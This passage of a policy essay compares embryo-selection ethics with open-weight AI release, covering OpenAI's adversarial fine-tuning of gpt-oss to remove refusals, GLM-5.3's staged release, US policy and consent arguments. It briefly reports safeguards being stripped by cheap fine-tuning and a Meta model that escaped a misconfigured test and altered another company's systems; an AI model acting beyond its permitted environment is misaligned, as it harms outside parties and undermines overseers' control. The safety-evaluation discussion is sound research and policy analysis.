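| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that somebody has stripped of safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting sites take further measures | Releases in stages, admits vetted researchers, or offers hosted access while it assesses a full release |
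| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example in cyberattack or biological threats | Suspends or postpones release |

Tse and colleagues would also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one far behind them would need only a simple check. The threshold for treating an ability as dangerous would be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer of an open model cannot screen users or cut them off.

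But this is guidance for developers, who apply it to themselves. Tiered release does not yet have an outside authority like the HFEA.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI recognized that this was the wrong measure, because an attacker can fine-tune the refusals away. They therefore fine-tuned the model themselves, as an attacker would.

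The researchers imagined an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

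OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company asked whether an attacker could raise the larger model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This second question concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow.

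The comparison baseline included one closed model, OpenAI's o3, in a version that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The baseline also included three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests, but did worse on the other three and at hacking. It was generally stronger in biology than the three open models, but often only slightly. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on unwritten laboratory know-how and clearly beat all three only on troubleshooting experiments. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. An internal OpenAI committee concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company released it.

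Wallace and colleagues point out that they fine-tuned only their own model, so the other open models could have done better than their scores suggest. The true marginal risk was therefore probably smaller than they measured. But the result could also understate future risk, because attackers who invent better training methods later can apply them to the same weights.

A common objection to testing open models is that attackers will use a different version from the one that passed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too. OpenAI's method answers the objection better, because testers can remove the safeguards first and then assess the model without them.

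Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who also wrote *Beyond the Binary*, object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing, under internal rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

The complaint about a moving target is valid for marginal risk. Suppose a regulator approved any open model that scored at most three points above the best existing one. After ten releases the best score could be 30 points higher, although every release had passed. OpenAI's High threshold does not move with each release, though OpenAI can rewrite it. Marginal risk still matters, because holding back a model achieves little when people can already download an equally dangerous one. A sensible rule would use both a fixed limit and a comparison with existing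 models.

OpenAI was already offering ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High capability in biology, as a hosted service. So its rules allowed it to sell access to such a model while keeping the weights private, which resembles a tier in the schemes above.

### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

The gpt-oss results are now out of date. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were still well below expert human hackers. On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but withheld its weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company planned two more weeks of tests and gave early access only to selected security partners. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's ability in this area had developed faster than the company expected.

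*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Z.AI's figures for the model. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for its predecessor but still behind both closed models. Z.AI published the weights on August 28.

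The delay was a real case of staged release, and Tse and colleagues present it as an example to follow. But two weeks is a short time to assess a model that had overtaken the leading closed models at finding security flaws. The praise for the delay also comes from a framework that Z.AI helped write. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the strongest hacking abilities. The two companies can keep that rule indefinitely, whereas Z.AI's restriction ended when it published the weights.

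The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that in September an American developer found that the newest open model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee estimates that removing the Chinese model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. If this model was GLM-5.3, as the timing suggests, the staged release gave some defenders a two-week start but did not keep the ability from attackers.

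### What the United States did in 2026

The American debate over Chinese models became urgent in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model. Axios reports that it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American models through distillation. The industry letter and Amodei's reply were part of the argument that followed.

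The administration already had a review system, but it did not cover these models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the June executive order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials completed the details in August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the voluntary review would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. American open models were exempt. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

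MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open models but thinks the exemption makes no sense. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because a contractor had set up the test wrongly, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and under the exemption it could do so without government review.

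One possible defence of the exemption is that if open models trail closed ones, officials who review the closed models will see each new ability before it becomes downloadable. CAISI (2026), the government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open model released on June 16, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December and comparable in hacking to Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI finished this assessment on July 8, three weeks after the model became available to download. This gap between open and closed models made the defence plausible then, but by November the House committee had concluded that the assumed six-month lead no longer held in cybersecurity.

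Congress has focused on Chinese models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). On November 20, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

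The chairs compare these models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

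*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists their main recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, create an AI "bill of materials" (a record of the components in a product), test Chinese models systematically, and have an American open-weight programme. None of these measures would stop a private person from downloading a Chinese model.

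### Could a national limit bind anyone?

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because published weights spread around the world "in minutes". MacCarthy answers that users usually get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face and may need a cloud company such as Amazon or Google to run them. American law can reach those companies. He compares a ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which have been worth having even though some people break them.

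His reply works better for the largest models, which few people can run on their own hardware, than for small models, which anyone can copy to a laptop and pass on. Tse and colleagues add that users do not need to strip the safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result.

A limit on models is harder to enforce than the British ban on PGT-P, because someone who downloads a model needs only a computer to run it. Couples who get their scores from abroad still need a clinic to transfer the embryo, so the state controls that step unless they also travel for treatment.

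Judging from the two cases, how well a limit works also depends on its purpose. A ban on PGT-P can largely succeed even if some couples evade it. The House chairs' proposals could succeed in the same way, since federal contractors have lawyers and a lot to lose. But a ban meant to prevent a biological attack must above all stop people who are already willing to commit a serious crime, and just one of them could cause a disaster.

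Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, goes further, arguing that restricting open models can make matters worse. If people lose legal access and have no supervised alternative, he expects them to turn to informal channels and to foreign providers that Western regulators cannot audit. Authorities would then see less of how people use the models, without a matching fall in risk. He is also concerned about fairness, because many poorer countries lack the computing power to train their own models and depend on open ones.

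Gomes supports the prediction with evidence from related fields. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restricting weights would increase the total risk, because he does not estimate how many people a ban would deter.

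His point about fine-tuning is more useful. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and less than $0.20. A law that covered only open weights would not cover this method, though a company that hosts a model can at least watch for such attempts and close the user's account.

Gomes also accepts that restriction would displace less activity if governments combined it with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. This resembles tiered release and the argument for bringing PGT-P into licensed British clinics. In both cases, a legal alternative brings back people with ordinary purposes but will not attract those who want to avoid supervision.

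Gomes would put the controls in the chips. Machines would keep signed records of large training runs and check in periodically with an authority, and any machine that missed a check-in would lose some capability. This could work across borders because few companies make advanced chips. It would need those companies' cooperation, and it would take many years because existing chips would stay in use.

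Amodei and MacCarthy both conclude that an effective limit has to include China. MacCarthy would make access to the American market depend on passing the same tests, which would give the US government leverage. Amodei thinks narrow cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. The case of GLM-5.3 modestly supports this view, since a Chinese company delayed releasing the model's weights over a security risk, though only for two weeks.

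A national rule could still help without China's participation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research finding that open models consistently trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If the most capable open models came from American developers, a mandatory test could delay the open release of a dangerous ability until a foreign developer caught up, and defenders could use the delay to repair their systems. The benefit shrinks as Chinese models approach the frontier.

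### P6 and the regulator of companies

P6, the premise that states have chosen worse than families, rests on the history of coercive eugenics. That history gives little reason to oppose a ban on PGT-P and no direct reason to oppose requiring developers to test models before release, since a regulator that stops a company from publishing model weights does not interfere with anyone's body.

The comparison with families also fails when the developer takes the parent's place. P6 requires the private party to choose better than the state would. Parents might do so, partly because they care about the child (P3). A company may care about its customers, but it also has to beat its competitors, so even a fairly mediocre regulator might choose better. For example, *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta published its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

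The old eugenics was cruel, but its officials were also confident in bad science, and in *Buck v. Bell* the Supreme Court deferred to them. That is a more general reason for caution about a regulator that acts on uncertain evidence and faces little review. Critics of AI regulation can point to a recent example, from the American government in June 2026.

After the Commerce Department's secret order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government decided who could have them back. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, but everyone else had to wait. CAISI, which had the technical staff, was under an order to stop work for most of the episode. The administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The public had Fable 5 again by early August, when Willison wrote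 about making a game with it.

Both models were closed, so the episode concerns state control of release in general. The security worries may well have been justified. But the government had no published standard, so outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting the public or pressuring Anthropic, a company it was already in dispute with. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in that dispute. This is a good reason for distrust, but the reason is the government's arbitrary use of power over companies, which has little to do with eugenics.

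An independent regulator is the obvious remedy, but American law has recently made one harder to create. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. If Congress set up a commission to license powerful models, its members would have no protection from a president who disliked a particular developer.

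The policy writer Dean Ball suggests that politicians decide how safe a model has to be, and that private technical bodies under government supervision work out how to measure it. This would limit political interference in individual tests, though developers might gain too much influence over the bodies that test them. thezvi warns against leaving the state with no powers at all. If courts forbade moderate controls on how people use models, he expects the government to stop developers from training them or to restrict access to them.

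P6 is therefore a reason to demand published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal, all of which are compatible with mandatory testing, but it does not show that developers should decide alone.

The analogy with parental choice is stronger when the parent is compared to the user of a model. Officials enforcing a ban on possession would have to search private computers or rely on hardware like the chips Gomes describes. Gomes wants safeguards for civil liberties and would begin with large training runs and the most capable models. Even so, a government that could slow down a person's computer for missing a check-in would have power over what she does at home. People who remember how states used such power over families have good reason to refuse it.

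## Consent: who agrees to the choice and who lives with it

When a couple choose an embryo, only they agree to the choice. The child cannot agree because she does not exist yet, and nobody asks people outside the family.

The argument for parental choice relies on P3, the premise that parents care about the child who lives with the result, and not on the child's consent. A separate premise, P4, covers bystanders. To apply the argument to model weights, a defender of open release needs something that protects the people who live with a model, as parents' care is supposed to protect the child.

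### Deciding for someone who does not exist yet

Critics of embryo editing sometimes object that the future child never agreed to it. *Is selecting better than modifying?* examines this objection and how far it also applies to embryo testing. Some opponents cite a right to inherit genes that nobody has artificially changed. The paper includes the counterargument that culture and parenting already influence how people's genes work.

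No child consents to an ordinary conception either, or to a doctor's choice of an embryo by its appearance. If the child's consent were necessary, it would be wrong to have children at all.

Parents can give proxy consent, a decision one person makes for another who cannot decide. They give it whenever they agree to an operation on a baby. Parents care about the child, and they also have a stake in the outcome because they will live with it for years.

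A proxy's authority still has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that parents in some religious communities are not allowed to refuse treatment for a child's serious disease, because the child should be able to grow up and choose her own beliefs. Ronald Green, who trusts parental love more than most, sees parents as both guardians who protect a child and gardeners who shape how she grows. He would let them select traits partly for their own reasons, but only if most informed people would agree that the choice is reasonably in the child's interests.

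Proxy consent fits embryo selection imperfectly. A parent who agrees to a baby's operation asks what would be best for that baby, while a couple choosing among five embryos are deciding which baby to have.

### Embryo A and embryo B

Suppose that embryo A would become a healthy child, and embryo B a child with a chronic illness but a life well worth living. The parents implant B, who grows up and learns what they did. If they had chosen A, B would never have been born, so she is not worse off than she would otherwise have been, even though it seems natural to say that they harmed her. A has no complaint either, as long as an embryo does not have the moral standing of a child.

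This is the non-identity problem, the puzzle that a choice which decides who will exist cannot make that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the problem to an idea that the philosopher Derek Parfit put as "what is bad must be bad for someone". If B's life is good and the choice affects nobody else, choosing her was bad for no one. The parents therefore seem to have done nothing wrong, which many people find hard to accept.

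The same problem arises in natural conception. McMahan and Savulescu (2023), in *Reasons and Reproduction*, use the Zika epidemic of 2015–16 as an example. British health officials advised people returning from affected areas to wait three months before conceiving, because the virus could damage a fetus's brain. A couple who waited had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Waiting did not protect the child they would have conceived at once, but the advice still seems right.

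McMahan and Savulescu compare three explanations of our moral reasons in such cases. If all that counts is whether someone ends up better or worse off, the officials had no reason to give their advice for the child's sake. If only total well-being counts, they had a good reason, but it would then generally be more important to create a happy person than to save someone's life, since a whole life contains more well-being than the remainder of one. McMahan and Savulescu therefore prefer a "two-tier" view, on which both considerations count but the reason not to make a particular person worse off is stronger. On this view, choosing B may be wrong even though it has no victim, and they think the law should allow it. The duty Savulescu defends, to choose the child with the best prospects, is also impersonal, since parents cannot owe it to a child who would not otherwise exist.

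The non-identity problem changes what P3 contributes. Selection cannot make the child who is born worse off unless her life is not worth living, so she needs her parents' protection less at that stage. Their love for her also cannot guide the choice, because they do not yet have a particular child to love and would presumably come to love either A or B. Their stake in the outcome can still guide it, because people who are going to raise a child have good reason to think carefully about how her life and theirs will go.

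Requiring only that a child's life be worth living sets what the philosopher Joseph Stramondo calls "an incredibly low bar" (quoted in Wallis, 2019, *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one's child?*). A defender of parental choice who relied on this standard alone would have no grounds to object to parents who deliberately picked the sickest of ten embryos, provided that the child's life was barely worth living.

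### Why editing one embryo is different

Suppose that doctors could also remove the cause of B's illness.

| What the parents do | Embryo A | Embryo B |
|---|---|---|
| Implant A | Lives in good health | Is never born |
| Implant B as it is | Is never born | Lives with the illness |
| Edit B and then implant it | Is never born | Lives in good health |

B is alive in both of the last two rows, so she can compare them. If her parents could have had the embryo edited safely and refused, she is worse off than she could have been. The same reasoning applies when an edit causes a disability. In an example from *He Jiankui´s gene‐editing experiment and the non‐identity problem*, someone deletes the genes for normal hearing from the embryo that becomes Jane. This harms her just as cutting her auditory nerves after birth would.

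The example assumes that the hearing child and the deaf child would be the same person. McMahan and Savulescu also assume this, and admit that they have no general theory to support it. Slightly changing an embryo's eye colour would surely result in the same person, but changing its sex might not.

In *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit*, Douglas and Devolder (2021) argue that editing benefits a child only if she would have existed without it, and parents who could not edit an embryo might have discarded it. *Heritable human genome editing* adds that if a clinic creates embryos to edit them, the plan as a whole determines who exists. Sparrow expects clinics to edit several embryos and implant the one that turns out best, which would combine editing with selection.

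McMahan and Savulescu reply with a case in which parents object on religious grounds to editing embryos but not to discarding them. The parents implant an embryo with a genetic disorder, and the child later complains. Telling her that they would otherwise have discarded the embryo does not answer her complaint, because they could have let her live without the disorder. This argument is convincing, at least where someone causes harm. A person who deliberately gave an embryo a disease should not escape blame by proving that he would otherwise have discarded it.

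In another of their examples, the same genes increase both creativity and the risk of bipolar disorder. One couple choose an embryo with those genes over one without them. A second couple have only one embryo and edit the genes in. Both children become severely ill and have little chance to be creative, but only the second child can say that her parents made her worse off, because they edited her genes instead of choosing between embryos.

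### A child's right to an open future

In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. His central example, which Millum discusses in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, is a two-month-old baby who cannot yet walk down the pavement but will have the right to do so later. Anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate that right in advance. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust", which others must preserve until the child is old enough to use them. Applied to genetics, this right would mean that parents should not choose traits that close off important options.

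One reply draws on the non-identity problem. Wallis quotes the philosopher Melissa Seymour Fahmy, who points out that the decision that supposedly narrows the child's future also gives her a future. B never had a wider range of options to lose. This reply works for selection but not for editing, because Jane would have had the wider range without the edit.

Millum has a more basic objection. The right is far too demanding if it protects every option an adult might want. Protecting only a reasonable range is plausible, but then somebody has to decide which options matter, and Feinberg gives no method for that. Millum also thinks the legs example is misleading, because cutting off a baby's legs is an assault on her now, whatever she might want to do later.

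He also denies that respecting the choices a child will make as an adult forbids others from deciding for her while she is young. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, it does not matter that he would refuse tomorrow, because respecting his autonomy means respecting what he decides now. A baby has made no decision to respect, so parents' duties to a baby need another basis. In practice, a right to a reasonable range of options would probably work much like the genetic minimum that Agar proposed to Sparrow.

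### Deaf parents who want a deaf child

In the best-known test of these ideas, two Deaf women looked for a deaf sperm donor because they hoped to have a deaf child. Such wishes are uncommon. In research that Wallis cites, 3% of American clinics offering IVF with embryo testing said they had provided the testing to couples who wanted to select for a disability.

The bioethicist Dena Davis thinks such a choice is wrong because the child will have fewer options, which she does not attribute to discrimination alone. Wallis answers that deafness can be a difference that leaves a person neither better nor worse off overall. Signed languages are full languages, and Deaf parents know from experience what a deaf life is like.

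Another critic, Silvia Camporesi, suggests that Deaf parents could bring up a hearing child in both the Deaf and hearing worlds. Wallis replies that the experience of hearing children with Deaf parents shows that this is difficult. The parents cannot fully share the child's hearing life, and may be unable to talk to the friends she brings home.

P3 is unusually strong in this case because the parents know the life they are choosing and will share it. But they also want a child like themselves, partly for their own sake. Green accepts such mixed motives, though his test might still rule out the choice because many informed people would not think deafness was in the child's interests.

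McMahan and Savulescu assume for the sake of argument that deafness is normally a disadvantage. They would still let parents select a deaf embryo, but would make it illegal to edit a hearing embryo to be deaf. In their view, refusing a cochlear implant for a deaf child is morally between these two choices, because the parents allow a disadvantage to continue without causing it.

One could also wait and ask the children. *The principle of genomic liberty* relies on their testimony, which is why it makes an exception for choices that would leave a child unable to communicate. Another essay by the same author, *The vision of Bill Thurston*, gives a reason not to judge too early. Thurston, a great geometer, was born with an eye condition that left him without depth perception, and as a first-grader he decided to practise visualising things every day. The essay suggests that the impairment may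 have helped him develop his gift, although Thurston credited the practice.

A reader of that essay asked why a state should wait a generation if it can already predict that children will regret an edit. This is a good question about editing, but with selection even the children's later testimony is hard to interpret. Asking a deaf woman whether her parents should have picked another embryo comes close to asking whether she would rather not exist, and most people with tolerable lives would answer no. Her contentment is therefore weak evidence that her parents chose well.

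### Habermas and the authorship of a life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic enhancement even when it gives the child useful abilities. As Wienmeister (2022) explains in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, Habermas thinks people can see themselves as authors of their own lives, and as one another's equals, partly because nobody chose their genes. A person whose parents chose her genes may feel that she is not the sole author of her life.

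*Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) separates two arguments about parents choosing a child's genes. The first is that parents who choose a trait usually hope the child will use it, and if she wants a different life, she still has the genes they chose for their plan. She can object when they send her to piano lessons, but she could not object when they chose her genes. The second is that a person needs to be able to think of herself as having existed before other people began to shape her, and she has no such starting point if her parents' values influenced her genes.

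Habermas gives the child's consent a role that most liberal eugenicists do not, though only as a guess about what she would say. Parents may presume her consent to preventing an extreme evil, such as a terrible disease, that nearly everyone would want to avoid, but not to a trait that merely appeals to the parents.

Liberals reply that some traits, such as a good memory, help with almost any plan of life, so parents can presume consent to those too. Habermas answers that being unable to forget can be a curse. But parents can't be expected to be certain. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* points out that a bedtime story could conceivably make a child deeply melancholy, and parents still have good reason to read it. The paper also finds a tension in Habermas's position, because he permits editing out a disease even though, if people need unplanned genes to see themselves as authors of their lives,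 that edit takes away unplanned genes too.

Other critics accuse Habermas of assuming that genes fix a person's character. Wienmeister defends him by reading his argument as a claim about how people understand themselves, which does not depend on exactly how much genes determine. This reading answers the scientific criticism but makes the argument a weaker basis for a ban, because a neutral state would want evidence that people whose parents chose their genes feel less free.

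Habermas discusses embryo testing as well as editing, but selection involves much less design than editing, and the gains from current scores are small. A couple who paid for the "cleverest" embryo may still expect a brilliant child and pressure her for years. Whatever the non-identity problem implies about the selection, she can fairly complain about the pressure, because she would still exist if her parents dropped their expectations.

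### Who lives with a released model

If the model is the child in this analogy, its consent matters only if it has interests, and AI companies disagreed about that in 2026. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, says that Anthropic does not know whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally) and that the possibility calls for caution. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), replied in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, and that a model trained to believe otherwise might be impossible to control. He has ruled out comparable welfare measures at Microsoft, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026). He could be right about control even if he is wrong about consciousness. If Anthropic's caution is justified,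 publishing a model's weights raises a moral concern, because strangers could run copies of the model and the developer could do nothing about how they treated those copies.

The people affected by a model are easier to assess. Someone who downloads a model for her own use consents for herself. She also meets the purpose of P3 better than a parent does, because she bears the result of her own choice. Her consent depends on what she knows, and a model that a stranger has fine-tuned may have flaws she doesn't know about. Robertson's allowance for rules on informed consent would let a state require publishers to describe known defects. If she sets the model up for her elderly father, she is deciding partly on his behalf, and her affection for him gives him some protection.

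The same consent helps a developer in the parent's place, since the people who download the model choose to do so. But they cannot consent for anyone else. Suppose a criminal fine-tunes an open-weight model to imitate a bank's letters and tricks a retired man out of his savings. The man agreed to neither the release nor the download. Unlike B, he existed before both, and without the fraud he would still have his money. He is worse off in the ordinary sense, so no one who contributed to his loss can use the non-identity problem as a defense.

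The developer might say that the criminal would otherwise have used a different model. This claim concerns marginal risk, not who exists, and it needs evidence about the other models. Even if true, the claim would not excuse the criminal, just as parents who give an embryo a disease cannot excuse themselves by saying they would otherwise have discarded it.

Over a long enough period, new technology affects who is born. Parfit asked how many people could say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Open-weight models may likewise change where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. But a man conceived after a model's release does not owe his existence to a fraud that someone commits against him decades later, so the fraud still makes him worse off.

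### Does anyone care about the victim?

The retired man's lack of consent does not settle whether the release was wrong. Drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission, and requiring consent from everyone who might be harmed would forbid most ordinary activities. In reproduction, however, the person whose life depends most on the choice has parents who expect to love her and live with her, while the people who made the fraud possible have no such tie to the retired man.

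The developer has never heard of the victim. It has some stake in the outcome, because a scandal could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit, but it bears little of his loss and may never learn of it. An honest downloader has no attachment to him either, and the criminal profits from harming him. P3 therefore holds when a user runs a model for herself, and more loosely when she runs it for people close to her. It fails for strangers, whether we treat the developer or the user as the parent.

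A legislature could increase the developer's stake by making it pay for damage it should have foreseen. But the developer would then be acting to avoid paying damages, not out of affection as a parent would, and liability would do little to deter a company that expected to go bankrupt before it had to pay. How much the failure of P3 matters depends on how large the harms are, which is a question about P4.

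### DNA and faces

*The principle of genomic liberty* makes an exception to parental choice to protect one kind of stranger, the person whose DNA would be used without her consent. The essay suggests that a person's exact genome might count as her property, and notes that parents might be able to copy it without meeting her. Unlike the future child, she already exists and can refuse, so a state can reasonably require her consent.

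Image models create a similar problem with faces. A man can fine-tune an open-weight image model on photographs from a woman's public profile and generate new pictures of her, including sexual ones. The essay does not discuss image models, so the comparison with cloning is an inference. The cases are alike in the relevant ways, because in both someone uses something that identifies another person, does not need to meet that person, and could have asked for consent.

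The essay leaves open how much shared DNA would be too much, but it would allow parents to copy a single rare variant that protects against disease. Similarly, a generated face that happens to have a stranger's nose doesn't wrong the stranger, but a recognisable sexual picture of her plainly does. The case for a prohibition may even be stronger for pictures, because an unauthorised clone would be a new person who might be glad to be alive, while a fake picture creates nobody who could benefit in that way.

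Anyone who accepts the exception for DNA should therefore let the state forbid such pictures. That is a reason to punish the people who make them, but not to ban image models altogether, just as a ban on cloning strangers would leave parents free to choose among their own embryos. But the ban on pictures would be much harder to enforce. Cloning, like embryo selection, requires a clinic, while a man can make the pictures alone at home, and the woman may not find out until he shares them.

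## Effects on people who had no part in the choice

If a liberal defence of embryo selection or open weights appeals to the harm principle, it depends heavily on P4, the premise that effects on others are small.

A private choice can harm outsiders on its own, or only when many people choose alike. A man who uses a model to empty a pensioner's bank account does harm regardless of what other people do with their models. One couple's choice of a son hurts nobody, but if enough couples in the same country choose sons, a generation of men will grow up with too few women to marry. Most worries about the social effects of embryo selection concern this second kind of harm.

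### A race for height

Gyngell and Douglas (2014), in *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, call this a collective action problem, which they define as a situation in which rational people, each acting in isolation, have a negative combined effect on wider society. They assume that parents want whatever is best for their own future child, so the problem can arise even if every parent is loving and well informed.

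The first example is height. Tall people earn more and are more likely to have a long-term partner, but the advantage comes from being taller than other people. If every child grows taller, nobody gains an advantage, and everyone has to pay for bigger buildings and vehicles, more food and more fuel. The invented scores below show why parents would select for height anyway. Being taller than most people adds 3 points to a child's score, being shorter subtracts 3, and living in a world of taller people subtracts 1 from every child's score.

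| | Other parents do not select | Other parents select |
|---|---|---|
| These parents do not select | 0 | −4 |
| These parents select | +3 | −1 |

Whatever other parents do, a couple get a better result for their child by selecting. If every couple selects, every child ends up with −1 instead of 0. A couple who refuse only make things worse for their own child.

Gyngell and Douglas doubt that the race for height would go very far. Among women, height has no link to well-being once researchers allow for health and income, so parents of girls have less reason to take part. At extreme heights, heart problems and difficulty finding a partner would outweigh the benefits. The race would also be slow, because selecting embryos by current scores adds only about 2.5 centimetres on average.

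Intelligence is harder to classify. Part of its value is relative, because a university with a fixed number of places cannot admit more students when all the applicants become cleverer. But clever people also make discoveries that everybody can use, so a race for intelligence might leave outsiders better off.

Other kinds of selection could benefit outsiders too. A child with a lower risk of heart disease may need less care at public expense, and one who resists an infection is less likely to pass it on. These benefits are inferences, and Gyngell and Douglas say little about them. Because today's scores are weak, both the benefits and the harms to outsiders are probably small, which supports P4 for now.

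Social divisions could still grow before the scores improve. Noema's *Optimized Offspring* reports one interviewee's view that selection will have no lasting genetic effect unless the rich marry only one another. The article counters that a genetic class requires only enough people who can pay for what others leave to chance. An investor in Nucleus has compared future embryo selection to a trust fund. A Live Science article (2026) says that people born without selection might face lower expectations and discrimination. That could happen even if the scores were worthless, as long as employers or potential spouses believed in them.

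### When everybody picks the same genes

Gyngell and Douglas's second example is immunity. One variant of the DARC gene protects people against malaria but makes them more vulnerable to HIV. Suppose that 3% of a population catch malaria and 5% catch HIV, and that HIV is at least as bad as malaria. Each couple then has good reason to choose the other variant, which protects against HIV. If they all do, nearly everyone becomes more vulnerable to malaria, and an outbreak could make so many people ill at once that hospitals and food supplies fail. A mixture of the two variants might keep outbreaks of both diseases moderate.

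A similar problem could arise with CCR5, the gene that He Jiankui tried to disable. One variant protects against HIV but may make people more vulnerable to pathogens that have not yet evolved. Vaccines could make inherited immunity less important, but growing antibiotic resistance could make it more important.

This worry is more serious for editing than for embryo selection. A couple can select only variants that at least one of them carries, and most people don't use IVF, so a popular variant would spread slowly.

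The third example is variety in how people think. Gyngell and Douglas cite research suggesting that groups tend to find better solutions when their members approach problems differently. Most parents want happy children, so they might select against genes that make depression or introversion more likely. But people prone to depression may have stronger analytic skills, and introverts may notice things that extroverts miss. If nearly all parents selected for cheerful extroverts, society could become worse at solving hard problems such as climate change.

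This argument depends on several uncertain claims. The genes would have to produce useful differences in thinking, parents would have to select against those genes often enough to matter, and the loss to society would have to outweigh the suffering that selection prevented. Depression is a heavy burden, and it seems harsh to ask parents to accept a higher risk of it in their children so that other people can work better in groups.

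*Great minds think different*, a later article on the same problem, accepts that private choice will not automatically produce the best mix of traits. It recommends comparing the failures of private choice with those of leaving the decision to officials. For depression, the second option would be unattractive, since an official who wanted to preserve variety would have to decide how many people prone to depression the country needs.

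*Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* describes another effect on outsiders. If parents can protect their children genetically against an environmental hazard, society has less reason to remove it. For example, children resistant to air pollution might grow up in a country that had stopped trying to reduce it, which would harm everyone without the resistance.

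### What happened when parents chose sons

Sex selection is the best-documented case of many parents making the same choice. Most of them have used ultrasound and abortion instead of embryo testing, but the effect on the population is the same.

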